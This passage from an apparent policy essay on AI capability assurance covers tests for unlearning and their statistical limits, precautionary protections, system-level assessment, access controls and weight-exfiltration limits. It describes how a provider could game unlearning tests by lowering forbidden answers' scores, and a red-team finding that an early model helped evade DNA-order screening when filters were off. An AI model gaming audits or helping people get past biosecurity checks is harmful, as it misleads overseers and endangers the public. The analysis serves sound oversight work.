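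The main test uses paraphrases of the deleted facts and of similar facts that the model never learned. For each fact, it compares how well the unlearned model and the original base model predict the answer. If the unlearned model does significantly better relative to the base model on the deleted facts than on the others, it has kept some of the knowledge.

This test can be worthless if the auditor uses too few facts. With *m* deleted facts and *n* comparison facts, the lowest *p*-value it can produce is

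$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

With four of each, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/70. But Yang and Yeung checked up to 20 unlearned models at a time, so they needed a *p*-value of 1/400 or lower to reject one. With four comparison facts, the test would have passed every model, however much the model remembered. With 16, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of 820 models.

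With 16 comparison facts, the test rejected the model that had kept everything in all 45 combinations of model and random seed, and accepted the model that had never learned the facts in 44. That is good for a screening test, but only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. An adversary could also cheat by lowering the forbidden answers' scores by a fixed amount, which was enough to pass every output-based test in 12 of the 45 combinations. Yang and Yeung's improved procedure for issuing full certificates returned "uncertified" in 30 of the 45.

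The auditor also needs a list of the deleted facts and a base model that never learned them, which a company may be unwilling or unable to provide. The facts were invented, so they didn't follow from anything else the models had learned. If the deleted facts came from a real science, a model could pass the test and still deduce them from what it retained.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that providers give evidence of deletion to users who ask for their data to be removed. The provider compares how likely the original and unlearned models are to produce the deleted text. A large drop, with no similar drop for retained text, counts as evidence. When an unlearning method doesn't produce a clear drop, further training creates one.

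The user has to trust the provider's calculation, because only the provider has both models. A more serious problem for anyone interested in capability is that the original model is still running with all its knowledge. In the second stage of the method, this model drafts each answer, and the software discards drafts that the comparison flags as containing deleted content. This output filter may satisfy someone who doesn't want a chatbot to repeat their personal details, but it gives no assurance that the knowledge is gone.

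### Treating the capability as present

If tests and audits leave this much doubt, a developer could assume that any capability it can't rule out is there. The case for doing so is strongest when protections cost far less than the harm they might prevent. Suppose they cost $20 million, an attack would do $20 billion of damage, and one in ten models with the ability would lead to an attack that the protections would have stopped. The protections are worth buying if the probability *p* that the model has the ability satisfies

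$$p \times 0.1 \times 20{,}000 > 20,$$

with costs in millions of dollars, or in other words if *p* is above 1%. In the earlier example of a strong elicitation test, a failure still left a 1.2% chance that the model was hiding the skill. On these invented figures, the developer should add the protections even though the model failed a good test. The Astra case also shows what can go wrong with waiting for certainty. If OpenAI had waited for its final assessment, it would have spent weeks working under weaker controls with a model that turned out to be at the Critical level.

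Taken literally, though, the rule applies to every general-purpose model. If nobody can prove that such a model lacks a capability, a developer would have to protect even a small homework tutor as if it were dangerous. Protections also have drawbacks, and Anthropic acknowledges that its stricter measures may sometimes block legitimate questions. A workable rule therefore needs a level of confidence at which a developer may treat a capability as ruled out, and developers rarely commit to one. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

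The rule also doesn't free developers from claims of absence, because there is usually a higher threshold. When Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter protections as a precaution, it also had to rule out the need for the next level of protection. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons, but still claimed that it could not help invent new ones. To avoid such claims entirely, a developer would have to apply its strongest protections to every model, and those would need to be strong enough for any capability the model might have.

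### Assurance for the whole system

Riegler and colleagues argue that policy focuses too much on the model. They built a system for finding security flaws that combines a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) with hand-written pattern detectors, a collection of known exploits and software that checks for crashes. The full system found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the same model produced no confirmed crashes and pointed to the right line of code for only two of the nine flaws. The claim that this model can't find security flaws would therefore be roughly true of the model alone, but wrong if applied to the full system.

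They conclude that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In their example, that is the person who built the software around the model, a role that EU law doesn't clearly cover. One difficulty is that this person may be an anonymous hobbyist whom no regulator can find.

The approach has a clear advantage for a hosted model, since the developer can acknowledge that the capability exists and limit who can use it. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners, while the public got Fable 5, which has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When a filter flags a biology request to Fable 5, the software sends it to another model, Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology, so part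 of the assurance still depends on a claim about what Opus 5 can't do.

Outsiders can also test safeguards more directly than they can test for the absence of a capability. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help in evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the external filters turned off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version with full safeguards had refused all along, but an attacker who got past the filters could have exploited the weakness. Fixing it made the deployed system safer without removing any of the model's knowledge.

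How well access controls work depends on the attacker's resources and access, much as a restricted claim depends on an adversary budget. Anthropic designed the security measures for Opus 4 mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other groups without state backing from stealing the weights. One measure limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. If the weights took up a terabyte and an intruder could send out one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. The protection is weaker against a government or an insider with permission to move the files.

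Restricting access to one model also doesn't restrict access to others. According to research that O'Brien and colleagues cited in 2025, open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. A company can restrict access to a dangerous capability for years, but this stops protecting the public once an open-weight model has the same capability.
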